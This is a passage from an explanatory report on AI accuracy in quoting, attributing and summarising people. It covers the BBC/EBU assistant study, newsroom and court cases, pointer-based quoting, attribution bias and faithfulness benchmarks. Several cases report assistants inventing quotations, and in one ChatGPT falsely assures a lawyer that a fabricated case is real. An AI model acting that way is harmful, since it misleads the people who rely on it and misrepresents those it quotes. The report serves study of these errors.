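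Zhang and colleagues also found real substitutions, in which a model replaced the correct word or character with a plausible alternative partway through a passage. These tended to happen where the model gave one continuation only a slightly higher probability than another. Training three small models on the copying tasks raised their average score from 52% to 91%, so the weakness comes at least partly from what developers train models to do.

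Studies that used models to analyse interviews differ on how accurately the models quote. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) sampled 21 of the 273 quotations that a model had selected from interviews and found all 21 word for word in the data. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 13%. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) found that dozens of excerpts from one of two model set-ups (27%) were interpretive summaries of what the participants had said, which would be false quotations if published in quotation marks.

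### The BBC and EBU study

The study that the BBC and EBU published in October 2025 is still the largest test of quotations in everyday assistants. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and were not designed to provoke mistakes. The 271 journalists who rated the answers did not know which assistant had produced them. They judged whether each quotation matched the words in the cited source and was attributed to the right speaker.

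In the table, the percentages for quotations are out of the answers that contained at least one quotation, and the other percentages are out of all the answers.

| | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers evaluated | 675 | 678 | 681 | 675 | 2,709 |
| Significant problem of any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Significant problem with sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
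| Significant problem separating opinion from fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Answers with direct quotations | 190 | 262 | 311 | 290 | 1,053 |
| Significant problem with quotations | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| Lesser problem with quotations | 23% | 25% | 26% | 36% | 28% |

The headline figure of 12% excludes lesser problems. With those included, 40% of answers had some fault in their quotations, and 56% of Gemini's did. The EBU classified problems by whether they had a material effect, so the lesser ones should mainly be small departures from the wording. But quotation marks indicate exact words, so the 40% figure matters to anyone who intends to republish a quotation.

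Copilot's 4% is only eight answers. Gemini's 20% may partly reflect its poor sourcing, because 42% of all its answers had no direct link to a source, and journalists cannot check a quotation without one. Gemini also accounted for 29 of the 51 answers whose quotations the journalists could not rate. But some of its quotations were clearly invented. For example, it described the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, in quotation marks, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", but the German broadcaster ZDF could not find the phrase in the source Gemini cited.

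The BBC had run an earlier round alone, using answers from December 2024. The share of BBC answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. Problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and problems with missing context from 22% to 13%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a difference that chance could explain in samples of this size. Gemini's rate of sourcing problems barely changed and was 47% in the second round, while the rates for the other three assistants fell to between 10% and 15%.

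The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the second round probably contained fewer questions about fast-moving news, on which assistants make more errors. The quotation results cannot be compared, because the first round's figure is a share of quotations and the later 12% is a share of answers. In the first round, 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*.

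The journalists were well qualified to judge quotations, but they had a stake in the results. They often assessed how an assistant had treated their own employer's work, and the broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use that work. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among the four but could not remove a general suspicion of AI. Project teams then reviewed every rating of "significant". This would have removed false alarms but not caught errors that a journalist had missed or rated too leniently, so the review could only lower the published rates.

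The prompts matter more for interpreting the sourcing results. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the broadcasters lifted their technical blocks on AI systems for the test. EBU suspects that the request led Gemini to make some of its false claims about drawing on a particular broadcaster. Journalists noted this fault in 54% of its answers. A user who simply asks a question might see fewer such claims, but the blocks would be in place, so the assistant might have to rely on worse sources.

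All these models are out of date, and ChatGPT's GPT-4o and Gemini's 2.5 Flash are now several generations behind. When EBU (2025) released the results, it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No repeat seems to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 figures. Current assistants may well improve on the 12%, but nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for them.

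### How a summary becomes a quotation in print

In four cases from 2026, professional writers failed to catch false quotations, and in at least two of them the words began as a summary. The New York Times corrected an article about Canadian politics that quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the editors' note on 10 May. An AI tool had summarized Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. The corrected article quotes a speech he gave in April, in which he did not call politicians who switched parties "turncoats".

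*Erroneous AI* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) adds that the Times's Canada bureau chief had written the article. It is unclear who noticed the error. The Times wrote that it had "learned" of it, and had no further comment for the Review. If the article appeared after the speech, the false quotation stood for less than six weeks.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, acted faster. It published an article containing quotations invented by an AI tool on Friday 13 February 2026, and its *Editor's Note* (2026) announced the retraction that Sunday. Scott Shambaugh, the software developer quoted in the article, had publicly objected that he never said those words. The site already had a written policy against publishing AI-generated material unless it was labelled and used as a demonstration. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published*, an incident summary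 that is itself marked as AI-generated, reports that the site dismissed the journalist and mentions ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code.

The problem went on for longer at Mediahuis, a European newspaper group. Peter Vandermeersch, a fellow there and former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, wrote a newsletter by working from AI summaries of reports. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, became suspicious of one post and then found false quotations in 15 of 53 posts. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) tells the story from the point of view of one of the eight people misquoted in the post that started the inquiry. Van den Bos contacted CJR in early March, and by the end of the month Mediahuis had suspended Vandermeersch.

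Vandermeersch wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. The CJR writer replied that there had been nothing to paraphrase. She had searched for any occasion when she might have discussed "immersive knowledge", the subject of her supposed quotation, and found none. Removing the quotation marks would still have left a false claim about her views. Similarly, if the Times had printed the Poilievre summary without quotation marks, readers would still have believed that he called people turncoats in his speech.

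Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects people's sense of reality, took the longest to correct. Rosenbaum writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026) that a New York Times reporter called him five days after the book's publication in May to ask about a quotation from an anonymous researcher. The newspaper ran its story two days later. The book contained 26 quotations that did not hold up, including one that the technology journalist Kara Swisher never said. By October, Rosenbaum had prepared a new edition and checked Swisher's corrected quotation with her.

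Rosenbaum says he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and that it "fixed" some quotations. This is his own account of an embarrassing failure, but it is plausible, since a model asked to polish a chapter may change the quotations too. The book had been through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but editors caught only obvious errors, such as dead links, and missed inaccurate quotations that read well. The same essay quotes ChatGPT's answer when Rosenbaum asked it for OpenAI's position on truth, which is no substitute for a statement from the company.

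We can't tell from these cases how often AI produces false quotations. All four involved prominent publications or writers, and each was discovered because somebody recognised the error and pursued it. False quotations in a little-read newsletter may never be found. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of such scandals for the trade magazine Press Gazette. The list could grow because errors have become more common, because more journalists use AI, or because more people are checking. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many AI-assisted articles were examined, including those without errors.

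*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) comes closer to measuring how often quotations are fabricated. Its researchers manually checked 100 newspaper articles that a detection program had labelled as AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled as human-written. They found at least one invented claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors included fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates, but the researchers gave no separate figure for quotations. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because a newspaper that publishes unedited AI text may be careless in other ways.

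### Invented quotations in court

False quotations have appeared in court filings even though a judge's published opinions are among the easiest records to check, since each has a citation that anyone can look up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers relied on judicial opinions and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. One opinion was attributed to three real appeal judges. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether that case was real, it said yes. Two weeks after the filing, the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge falsely named as an author.

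A false quotation from a real case is harder to catch than an invented case, because a clerk who only checks that the case exists will find nothing wrong. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin lists false quotations separately from invented cases and misrepresented ones in his public database of court decisions about AI errors. Like Press Gazette's list, the database can only include errors that somebody noticed, and it doesn't show how common they are in court filings overall.

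Deleting the quotation marks around an invented quotation corrects a legal filing only if the judge really held what the sentence says. If the model also invented the reasoning, the filing still misstates the law and is harder to check, because readers no longer have an exact phrase to search for.

### Copying by pointer

Software can prevent copying errors by inserting quotations itself instead of relying on the model to write them. mattyyeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes such a system, developed at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices. The software divides each document into short passages and gives each one a unique label. When a user asks a question, the model receives the relevant passages with their labels and writes an answer, putting a label wherever a quotation should go. The software then looks up each label in a database and inserts the stored passage. It discards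 any quotation text the model wrote alongside the label, and rejects the quotation if the label does not exist.

Suppose Lindqvist's sentence from the *Harbour Gazette* is passage 14. The model can choose passage 14 or another passage, but it cannot change "would" to "will". It also could not have produced the Poilievre quotation, because a summary that the model composed itself has no label.

In a test of 60 cases with a GPT-4 model, all the text in the quotation boxes was genuine, as the design guarantees. The selected passage was relevant in 92% of cases, so the system sometimes displayed real but irrelevant quotations. Unsupported statements in the model's own prose fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven cases to one. The result is only suggestive because the test was small and the dataset is private.

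Commercial systems now offer the same method. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a feature of its Claude models that splits documents into sentences and attaches to claims the positions of the sentences that support them. The software extracts the cited text from the document, and Anthropic guarantees that each citation points to a real place in the documents provided, but not that every claim will have a citation. The software cannot cite scanned pages without machine-readable text.

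Quoting whole sentences also preserves any conditions within them. Lindqvist's condition about the night buses is in the same sentence as her promise to vote for the charge, so a system that quotes the full sentence has to include it. A condition in the next sentence could still be lost.

A pointer guarantees only that the quotation matches the stored text. If a news site misquoted Trudeau, the software will copy the misquotation. If the passage comes from an interview transcript, the model may credit the interviewer's words to the guest. The model can also misstate what a genuine quotation means, or present Lindqvist's 2024 statement as her view today.

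The protection also ends when the text leaves the system. Rosenbaum's quotations apparently changed while he was using AI to edit the book. The same could happen to a quotation inserted by pointer if an author pasted it into a draft and asked an assistant to improve the style. A publisher would have to lock the quotations during editing, or run the matching check again on the final text.

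## Crediting the right person

A model can quote someone word for word and still credit the wrong person, for example when it guesses the author from the words alone or mixes up the speakers in a meeting. A model that summarises what many people said can also leave some of them out.

### Naming the author of a quotation

In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to say who wrote each of a set of short quotations, 5 to 30 words long. The models could not search the web and did little or no reasoning before answering, so the test measured what they remembered. One of the paper's two datasets contains 7,964 quotations, with equal numbers from Black women, Black men, White women and White men. On these, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, named the right author 26.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well, and several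 other models scored below 10%.

GPT-5.1 named the wrong author for about 60% of the quotations, more than twice as often as it named the right one, and named nobody for about 13%. The authors were not especially famous (a typical name brought up about 100,000 Google results), and accuracy was higher for the better-known ones. An assistant that finds the quotation online should do far better. When Berman and colleagues put the right author among five retrieved quotations, the models' accuracy was nearly perfect.

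GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten points more accurate for White men than for any other group. In the other dataset, which compares White, Black, Latino and Asian authors, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian ones. Fame doesn't easily explain the gap, because Berman and colleagues had matched the groups by the number of Google results for each author's name. For 3,188 of the quotations, they also searched for the name together with the exact words and found similar numbers of results for Black and White men and women. The cause of the gap remains unclear. Search counts are only a rough guide to what was in a model's training data, and they combine results for people who share a name.

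Models also sometimes leave the author out. When asked to summarise the context in which a quotation was written, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47.1% of the quotations by White men and 63.9% of those by Black women. In one case it omitted Alice Walker, whom it had identified correctly when asked directly. The prompt didn't ask for a name, so these omissions aren't strictly errors, but they give some authors less credit than others.

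These omissions are also fairly easy to reduce. When the supplied material included the author's name, GPT-5.1 omitted it for only about 4% of the quotations in the same dataset. Some weaker models still omitted names more often for some groups than for others. GPT-OSS-120B omitted the name for 16% of White authors' quotations and 32% of Latino authors'. But when the request included the words "mentioning the author if relevant", all the models named the author almost every time.

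### Errors that start in the recording

Software that transcribes a meeting has to turn the audio into text, divide it by voice (a step called diarisation) and match each voice to a person, so it can name the wrong speaker before anyone asks for a summary. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, point out that while a missing word loses information, crediting a word to the wrong person can attribute to them a promise they never made.

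Researchers tested transcription systems on single-microphone recordings of office meetings and dinner parties, some with added noise. The systems had to identify each speaker consistently across recordings. The best system, which was the researchers' own product, averaged 47 errors per 100 words, and the runner-up averaged 55. These errors include missing and misheard words as well as misattributed ones, but a transcript with that many errors is still too unreliable to settle who promised what.

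*OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems assign tasks from meetings to the right people. The researchers work for Otter.ai, which sells meeting software. They generated meetings of fictional companies with synthetic voices, so they knew the right answers. From the audio of one meeting, a system built on OpenAI models named the right person for 48.5% of tasks. A system built on Google's Gemini models recovered 96% of the numbers mentioned but only 6.9% of the right names. When the systems also had company documents and samples of each person's voice, their scores for naming the right person rose to 69.0% and 63.0%. A recording often doesn't include a speaker's name, so much of the improvement probably came from learning who was in the meeting.

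When the transcript has the correct names, strong models seldom mix up the speakers. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) used 20 transcripts in an automated search for questions that meeting assistants answer badly. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions, and the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. Wrong speakers made up 16.0% of all failures and a smaller share of GPT-5.2-chat's, so GPT-5.2-chat named the wrong speaker on fewer than one question in 100, even though the search favoured hard questions.

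### Tracing a summary back to its speakers

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows that ordinary measures of summary quality fail to detect when a summary credits an opinion to the wrong speaker. In its example, John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste, and Ringo wants pastries instead. BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning, gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions and only 0.62 to a correct paraphrase, because the swapped version still contained nearly all the right words.

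A checker has to work claim by claim to catch the swap. She breaks the summary into *atomic claims*, the smallest parts she can check separately, and notes whom the summary credits with each. For each claim, she then looks for the speaker whose words support it. For "Paul supports the spending," she finds support for the spending in John's speech but not in Paul's, so she records a wrong speaker. If no speech supports a claim, the model has invented it, and if the summary names nobody, the attribution is missing. Finally, she counts each speaker's correctly credited claims to find anyone who has none.

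Cunningham and colleagues automated the check in the opposite direction. A model reads only the summary and extracts what it contains about one speaker's issues, position, arguments and proposals. BERTScore then compares this extract with the speech. Three people judged the extracts for 30 speakers and rated 96% of them accurate. Under this method, the swapped doughnut summary correctly scores lower than the paraphrase, but only narrowly (0.50 against 0.56). Omissions are easy to detect because an omitted speaker scores 0, but a reversed opinion is harder to tell from a loose paraphrase.

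### The representation ratio

A simple way to express the result is the *representation ratio*, which is a speaker's share of the summary's claims divided by their share of the source's claims. A ratio of 1 means the speaker has the same share of both. Suppose three speakers make 50%, 30% and 20% of the claims in a debate, and a summary with ten claims gives them 6, 4 and 0. Their ratios are 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33, and 0 / 0.2 = 0. The summary leaves out the third speaker, and the second gains the most in proportion to their share of the debate.

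One such summary is weak evidence, because a program that picked ten claims at random from a long debate would miss the third speaker, who made 20% of the claims, about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The ratio also can't be close to 1 for someone who made only 5% of the source's claims. Their proportional share of a ten-claim summary is half a claim, so their ratio must be either 0 or at least 2. The ratio is therefore more informative when averaged over many summaries. It also depends on the counting rules, such as whether a point that three people made counts once or three times. Claims that the summary credits to the wrong person shouldn't count towards that person's ratio.

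### Who gets left out

Studies of actual summaries use other scores but look for the same kind of imbalance. Cunningham and colleagues had five models, all since surpassed by newer ones, summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in total. They scored each speech from 0 to 1 by how well the checking model could recover it from the summary.

The table shows the scores their regression implies for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate. In the stepwise method, the model first summarises each speech separately, then combines the issues, positions, arguments and proposals by theme.

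| Model | One step: start | Middle | End | Stepwise: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Speakers in the middle scored lowest with every model except GPT-5. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this pattern. The stepwise method evened out the scores, partly by lowering those of the first speakers, which fell from 0.46 to 0.38 with Claude Sonnet 4. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 ended up covering all speakers about equally but still lost most of what they said, so fairness should be measured together with quality.

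Part of the early speakers' advantage may be deserved, because the member responsible for a report and the party groups' spokespeople usually open the debate. But that can't explain why Phi-4 favoured the last speakers in the same debates. The middle is also covered less well in summaries of much shorter conversations. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) examined 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B had written of chats between one person and an AI assistant, and found that 29.7% skipped at least one turn, most often a middle one.

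The language of a speech also affected its score in the parliamentary debates, though less than speaking order did. Speeches in languages with fewer Wikipedia articles scored lower, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The translations may have lost some of the meaning, or the scoring software may be worse at comparing English with less common languages.

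The Claude models also reproduced more of what left-of-centre members had said. The difference for other groups was mostly omitted content, and the models did not misreport their views more often. The comparison controlled for speaking order but not for the content of the speeches, so a party might score lower because its members make fewer concrete proposals.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries of public consultations represent people with minority views slightly less well. In the study, 1,000 Americans answered each of two questions and said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Those who thought it did were represented less well, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question on tariffs and by about 0.02 for one on how AI changes life. When software instead identified opinions with unusual content, the gaps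 averaged 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, a specially trained model assigned all these scores, and its ratings agree only moderately with people's (a correlation of about 0.48).

The people who felt they were in a minority were mostly not the ones whose opinions the software rated as unusual. One person felt alone in being unsure about tariffs, but many others were unsure too. Another did not feel unusual, but hardly anyone else had written their argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race. A consultation that protects only people who say they are in a minority would miss the second person. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference in this study, perhaps because each was much shorter than a parliamentary speech.

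### Should a summary be proportional?

A good summary need not give people space in proportion to how much they said. One person may talk about procedure for half a meeting, while another raises the one objection that defeats the plan. People also repeat each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, imagine a hotel with 67% positive reviews, mostly about the same two topics, and 33% negative reviews spread evenly over four. A proportional six-sentence summary would give four sentences to the positive reviews, so it would repeat their two main topics and leave out two of the four complaints.

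If every side gets equal space, a handful of dissenters could take up half the summary. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) measured summaries of news from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets against two standards, equal space for each side and space in proportion to its number of articles. With six left-wing articles, two centrist and two right-wing, each side would get a third of the summary under the first standard, but 60%, 20% and 20% under the second, so no summary can meet both. The 13 open-weight models in the study tended to under-represent centrist views, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

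Li and colleagues propose measuring coverage instead of space. For each review, they estimate the share of the summary's claims that the review supports. One sentence praising the view can cover twenty reviews that praise it, so a point gets no extra space for being repeated. Their measure, Equal Coverage, averages these shares over all reviews (*p*) and within each group (*pₖ*), then takes the mean of |*p* − *pₖ*| across the groups. A score of 0 means perfectly even coverage. If 20 positive reviews average 0.30 and 10 negative ones average 0.15, the overall average is 0.25 and the score is (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075. In a small test with 25 summaries, people's judgements of fairness agreed with this measure more than with proportionality.

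These scores can't show whether leaving out a particular speaker was a mistake, but they can show whether the omissions follow a pattern that nobody would defend. An editor may have good reasons to drop a repetitive speaker, but those reasons should not consistently apply to whoever speaks in the middle. Li and colleagues' other measure, Coverage Parity, averages each group's gains and losses over many summaries, so that chance imbalances cancel out and consistent ones remain. A tester could also shuffle the speeches and have the model summarize them again. If the model includes a speech when it comes first but drops it when it comes tenth, the speech's content can't be the reason.

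## Paraphrases and summaries: whether the text supports them

A summary of one person's text can attribute views to the author that the text doesn't contain, even though it is unlikely to credit the wrong speaker. Searching the text for exact wording can't verify a paraphrase, so someone has to judge whether the text supports each claim.

### Scoring a summary claim by claim

Suppose Tom Adeyemi, the fictional shopkeeper, writes a short opinion piece for the *Harbour Gazette*:

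> The council plans to charge cars to enter the old town from June. I have sold shoes there for 22 years, and I expect the charge to lose me a third of my customers, because most of them drive in from the villages. I know the air is bad. I would back a charge on delivery lorries tomorrow. I would even accept one on cars if the villages first got a bus every half hour. They now get two a day.

A model summarises it:

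> Tom Adeyemi has sold shoes in the old town for 22 years. He expects the planned charge on cars to lose him a third of his customers, most of whom drive in from the villages. He would support a charge on delivery lorries, which he blames for the bad air.

A checker splits the summary into atomic claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "which" with "delivery lorries". For each claim, she finds the most relevant passage and tests for *entailment*, which means checking whether the passage, if true, would make the claim true.

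| Atomic claim | Most relevant passage | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi sells shoes in the old town. | "I have sold shoes there" | Yes |
| He has done so for 22 years. | "for 22 years" | Yes |
| He expects the charge on cars to cost him a third of his customers. | "I expect the charge to cost me a third of my customers" | Yes |
| Most of his customers drive in from the villages. | "most of them drive in from the villages" | Yes |
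| He would support a charge on delivery lorries. | "I would back a charge on delivery lorries tomorrow" | Yes |
| He blames delivery lorries for the bad air. | "I know the air is bad" | No |

The faithfulness score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, here 5/6, or 83%. Adeyemi doesn't write that he blames the lorries, though a reader might guess it. The score depends on how finely the checker splits the summary. If she treated the first two claims as one, the score would be 4/5, or 80%.

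*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) used four programs that automate these steps. FActScore labels each claim as supported or not and reports the supported share. SAFE drops claims irrelevant to the original question and runs up to five rounds of Google searches on each of the others. FaStFact skips the search when its confidence in the answer is at least 99.5%. VeriScore first discards opinions, metaphors and hypothetical statements, then gives each remaining claim a score from 0 to 1.

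Researchers designed these programs to check facts about the world, and some of their shortcuts work poorly for checking a person's positions. VeriScore's filter might remove the claims about what Adeyemi expects and what he would support, because the first is an opinion and the second a hypothetical. Three of the remaining four claims would have support, so the score would fall to 75% even though the summary had not changed. Wording each claim as a fact about the author ("Adeyemi expects…") should reduce this problem. Searching the web creates another problem, because it may confirm that lorries pollute the old town, but that isn't evidence that Adeyemi blames them.

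### Entailment models, questions and LLM judges

The entailment test can be automated in three main ways. The first is an entailment model, a fairly small program trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailing, contradicting or neither. It needs little computing power and always gives the same result for the same pair. According to Liu and colleagues, such models catch swapped names and added or missing negations, but changed quantities, reversed causes and reordered events remain hard to detect. A model that compares the claim with one sentence at a time can also miss support that is spread over several sentences. The claim "Adeyemi wants more buses to the villages than they have now", for example, is supported only by the last two sentences of his piece taken together.

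A question-answering check turns the summary into questions, answers each one from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. The question "What does Adeyemi blame for the bad air?" has the answer "delivery lorries" in the summary but no answer in the source. The method works well for names, dates and numbers, and it shows which detail is wrong. But it tests only the details the program asks about, and a crude comparison would treat "a third" and "33%" as different answers.

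An LLM judge can read the whole text and follow instructions, such as treating a condition as part of the claim it limits. It can also explain its verdict. But the verdict may change with the prompt, and the judge may rely on what it learned in training instead of the text. One remedy is to show the judge examples of errors that people have marked. The 2025 paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduced FaithJudge, which uses such examples, and reported that they substantially improved its evaluations.

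For a short opinion piece, an LLM judge that has to quote the supporting passage is probably the best choice of the three, since a person can check the quote in seconds. An entailment model makes more sense for screening thousands of summaries.

### From SummEval to current leaderboards

The older benchmarks mostly used news. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) describes one of the best known, SummEval, for which people rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, 1,600 summaries in all. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on consistency with the article, coherence, fluency and relevance. The articles averaged only 359 tokens (words or parts of words). *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) lists other widely used tests from that period, including FactCC and SummaC, which classify claims as consistent or inconsistent with the source, and QAGS and FEQA, which check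 consistency by asking questions. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, because current models summarise much longer documents and make subtler mistakes.

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported statements, has run a public leaderboard for model summaries since 2023. In late 2025 it replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some of them up to 32,000 tokens long, on subjects from sport to law. Vectara prompts each model to use only the article, to infer nothing and to keep the summary to a fifth of the article's length. Vectara's own detector scores the summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a "hallucination".

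At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, with 3.3% of its summaries flagged. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, and above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles. All these models have since been replaced, so the figures describe late 2025.

Vectara counts the summaries that contain an error rather than the unsupported claims, so models that write more are at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each had an independent 1% chance of making an unsupported claim every time they made a claim. If one wrote ten-claim summaries and the other wrote twenty-claim summaries, about 10% of the first model's summaries and 18% of the second's would contain an error. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, but readers have to adjust for length themselves.

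On the Grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, from about the same time (December 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Grok 4 54.7% and the older o3 36.2%, each give or take about two points. As with Vectara, the newest model did not come first. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test, judge models first rejected answers that did not properly address the request, then checked whether the document supported the rest. A faithful but unhelpful answer therefore failed, so Gemini 3 Pro's score doesn't mean that 31% of its answers were unfaithful. The first version averaged the verdicts of three judge models from different companies, so that no single company's model decided the score.

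### Summaries by people and by newer models

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published a larger comparison between people and newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They used five existing collections of documents with human summaries. The table gives the average score from the four claim-checking programs when they could consult only the source.

| Collection | Material | Documents | Human summaries | Average of the five models |
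|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | 695 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| SciNews | Scientific papers, summarised for the public | 4,188 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| DiverseSumm | Sets of news articles about one event | 245 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| VISTA | Conference talks | 1,859 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| EurLexSum | EU laws in 24 languages | 4,512 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Human summaries did better on every collection except SciNews, where science writers had added background that was not in the papers. When the programs could also search the web, the human summaries did better on SciNews too. Liu and colleagues conclude that checking against the source alone penalises useful context. Allowing such context is reasonable for science news, but an attribution needs to be checked against the source alone because even a true addition can misreport someone, as with the mayor's bridge.

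The absolute scores look far too low to combine with Vectara's. If a quarter of claims really lacked support, about 94% of ten-claim summaries would contain at least one such claim, but Vectara's detector flagged 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries. The documents and models differ, but the programs probably also miss the right passage for many claims, especially in a novel, and mark those claims as unsupported.

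People also rated 1,820 of the documents' summaries. Three raters, who had passed a test that most applicants failed, saw the source, the human summary and the five models' summaries without knowing who wrote each summary. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. On scales from 1 to 5, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led for coherence. A reader who judges a summary by how well it reads may therefore prefer the less faithful one.

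The human summaries were made in different ways. Those for the conference talks, for example, were the abstracts of the speakers' own papers. In case models had seen the published summaries in training, Liu and colleagues paid 81 people to write 120 new ones without AI, and the humans' lead over the models grew slightly. This is surprising for the novels, which can exceed 100,000 characters, because the writers had only two hours for each summary. The raters may also not have checked summaries of such long texts thoroughly.

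Length mattered for the models too. On scientific papers, human summaries led the models' in faithfulness by 0.26 points for the shortest third and 0.57 for the longest, so the gap may well be smaller for a newspaper column. More thorough instructions helped the models modestly. In a test on 120 documents, raters preferred the human summary for faithfulness 74% of the time when the model had a one-sentence prompt, 68% when it had the detailed prompt and 64% when it also checked and revised its draft.

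To illustrate the errors, Liu and colleagues asked each model to write an abstract of their own paper, and found eight errors in the five abstracts. GPT-5.4 named the wrong model as closest to human quality. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced one measure of agreement with another and counted eight language metrics instead of seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro misnamed FaStFact as "FactCheck", and Qwen3.5 gave a range of figures for a program when the paper gave none. One paper isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but the mistakes are fluent and specific, so a reader without the original would have no reason to suspect them.

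*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) found a narrower gap in the same month, even with older models. Ten specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word answer to a clinical question, with references. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and a Claude Sonnet model answered the same questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each specialist then graded the answers to five questions other than their own, without knowing who had written them, starting from ten points and subtracting one for each flaw.

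Average correctness scores were 9.14 for the experts, 9.12 for Sonnet, 8.56 for Llama 3.1 and 8.16 for GPT-4o. For completeness, the experts scored 8.86 and Sonnet 8.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten questions are too few to show that Sonnet matched the experts. The graders also preferred the expert's answer in 26 of 50 cases, when choosing at random among the four answers would give 12 or 13. The experts lost the fewest points for misinterpreting research, and Sonnet lost the fewest for invented content.

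Liu's raters compared each summary with the one source they were given, which was often very long. The specialists graded short answers drawn from many papers and could use their own knowledge of headaches, so their correctness score is closer to factuality than to faithfulness. Liu's design is more relevant to reports of what one person wrote, though none of the study's five collections consists of opinion pieces or interviews.

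### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

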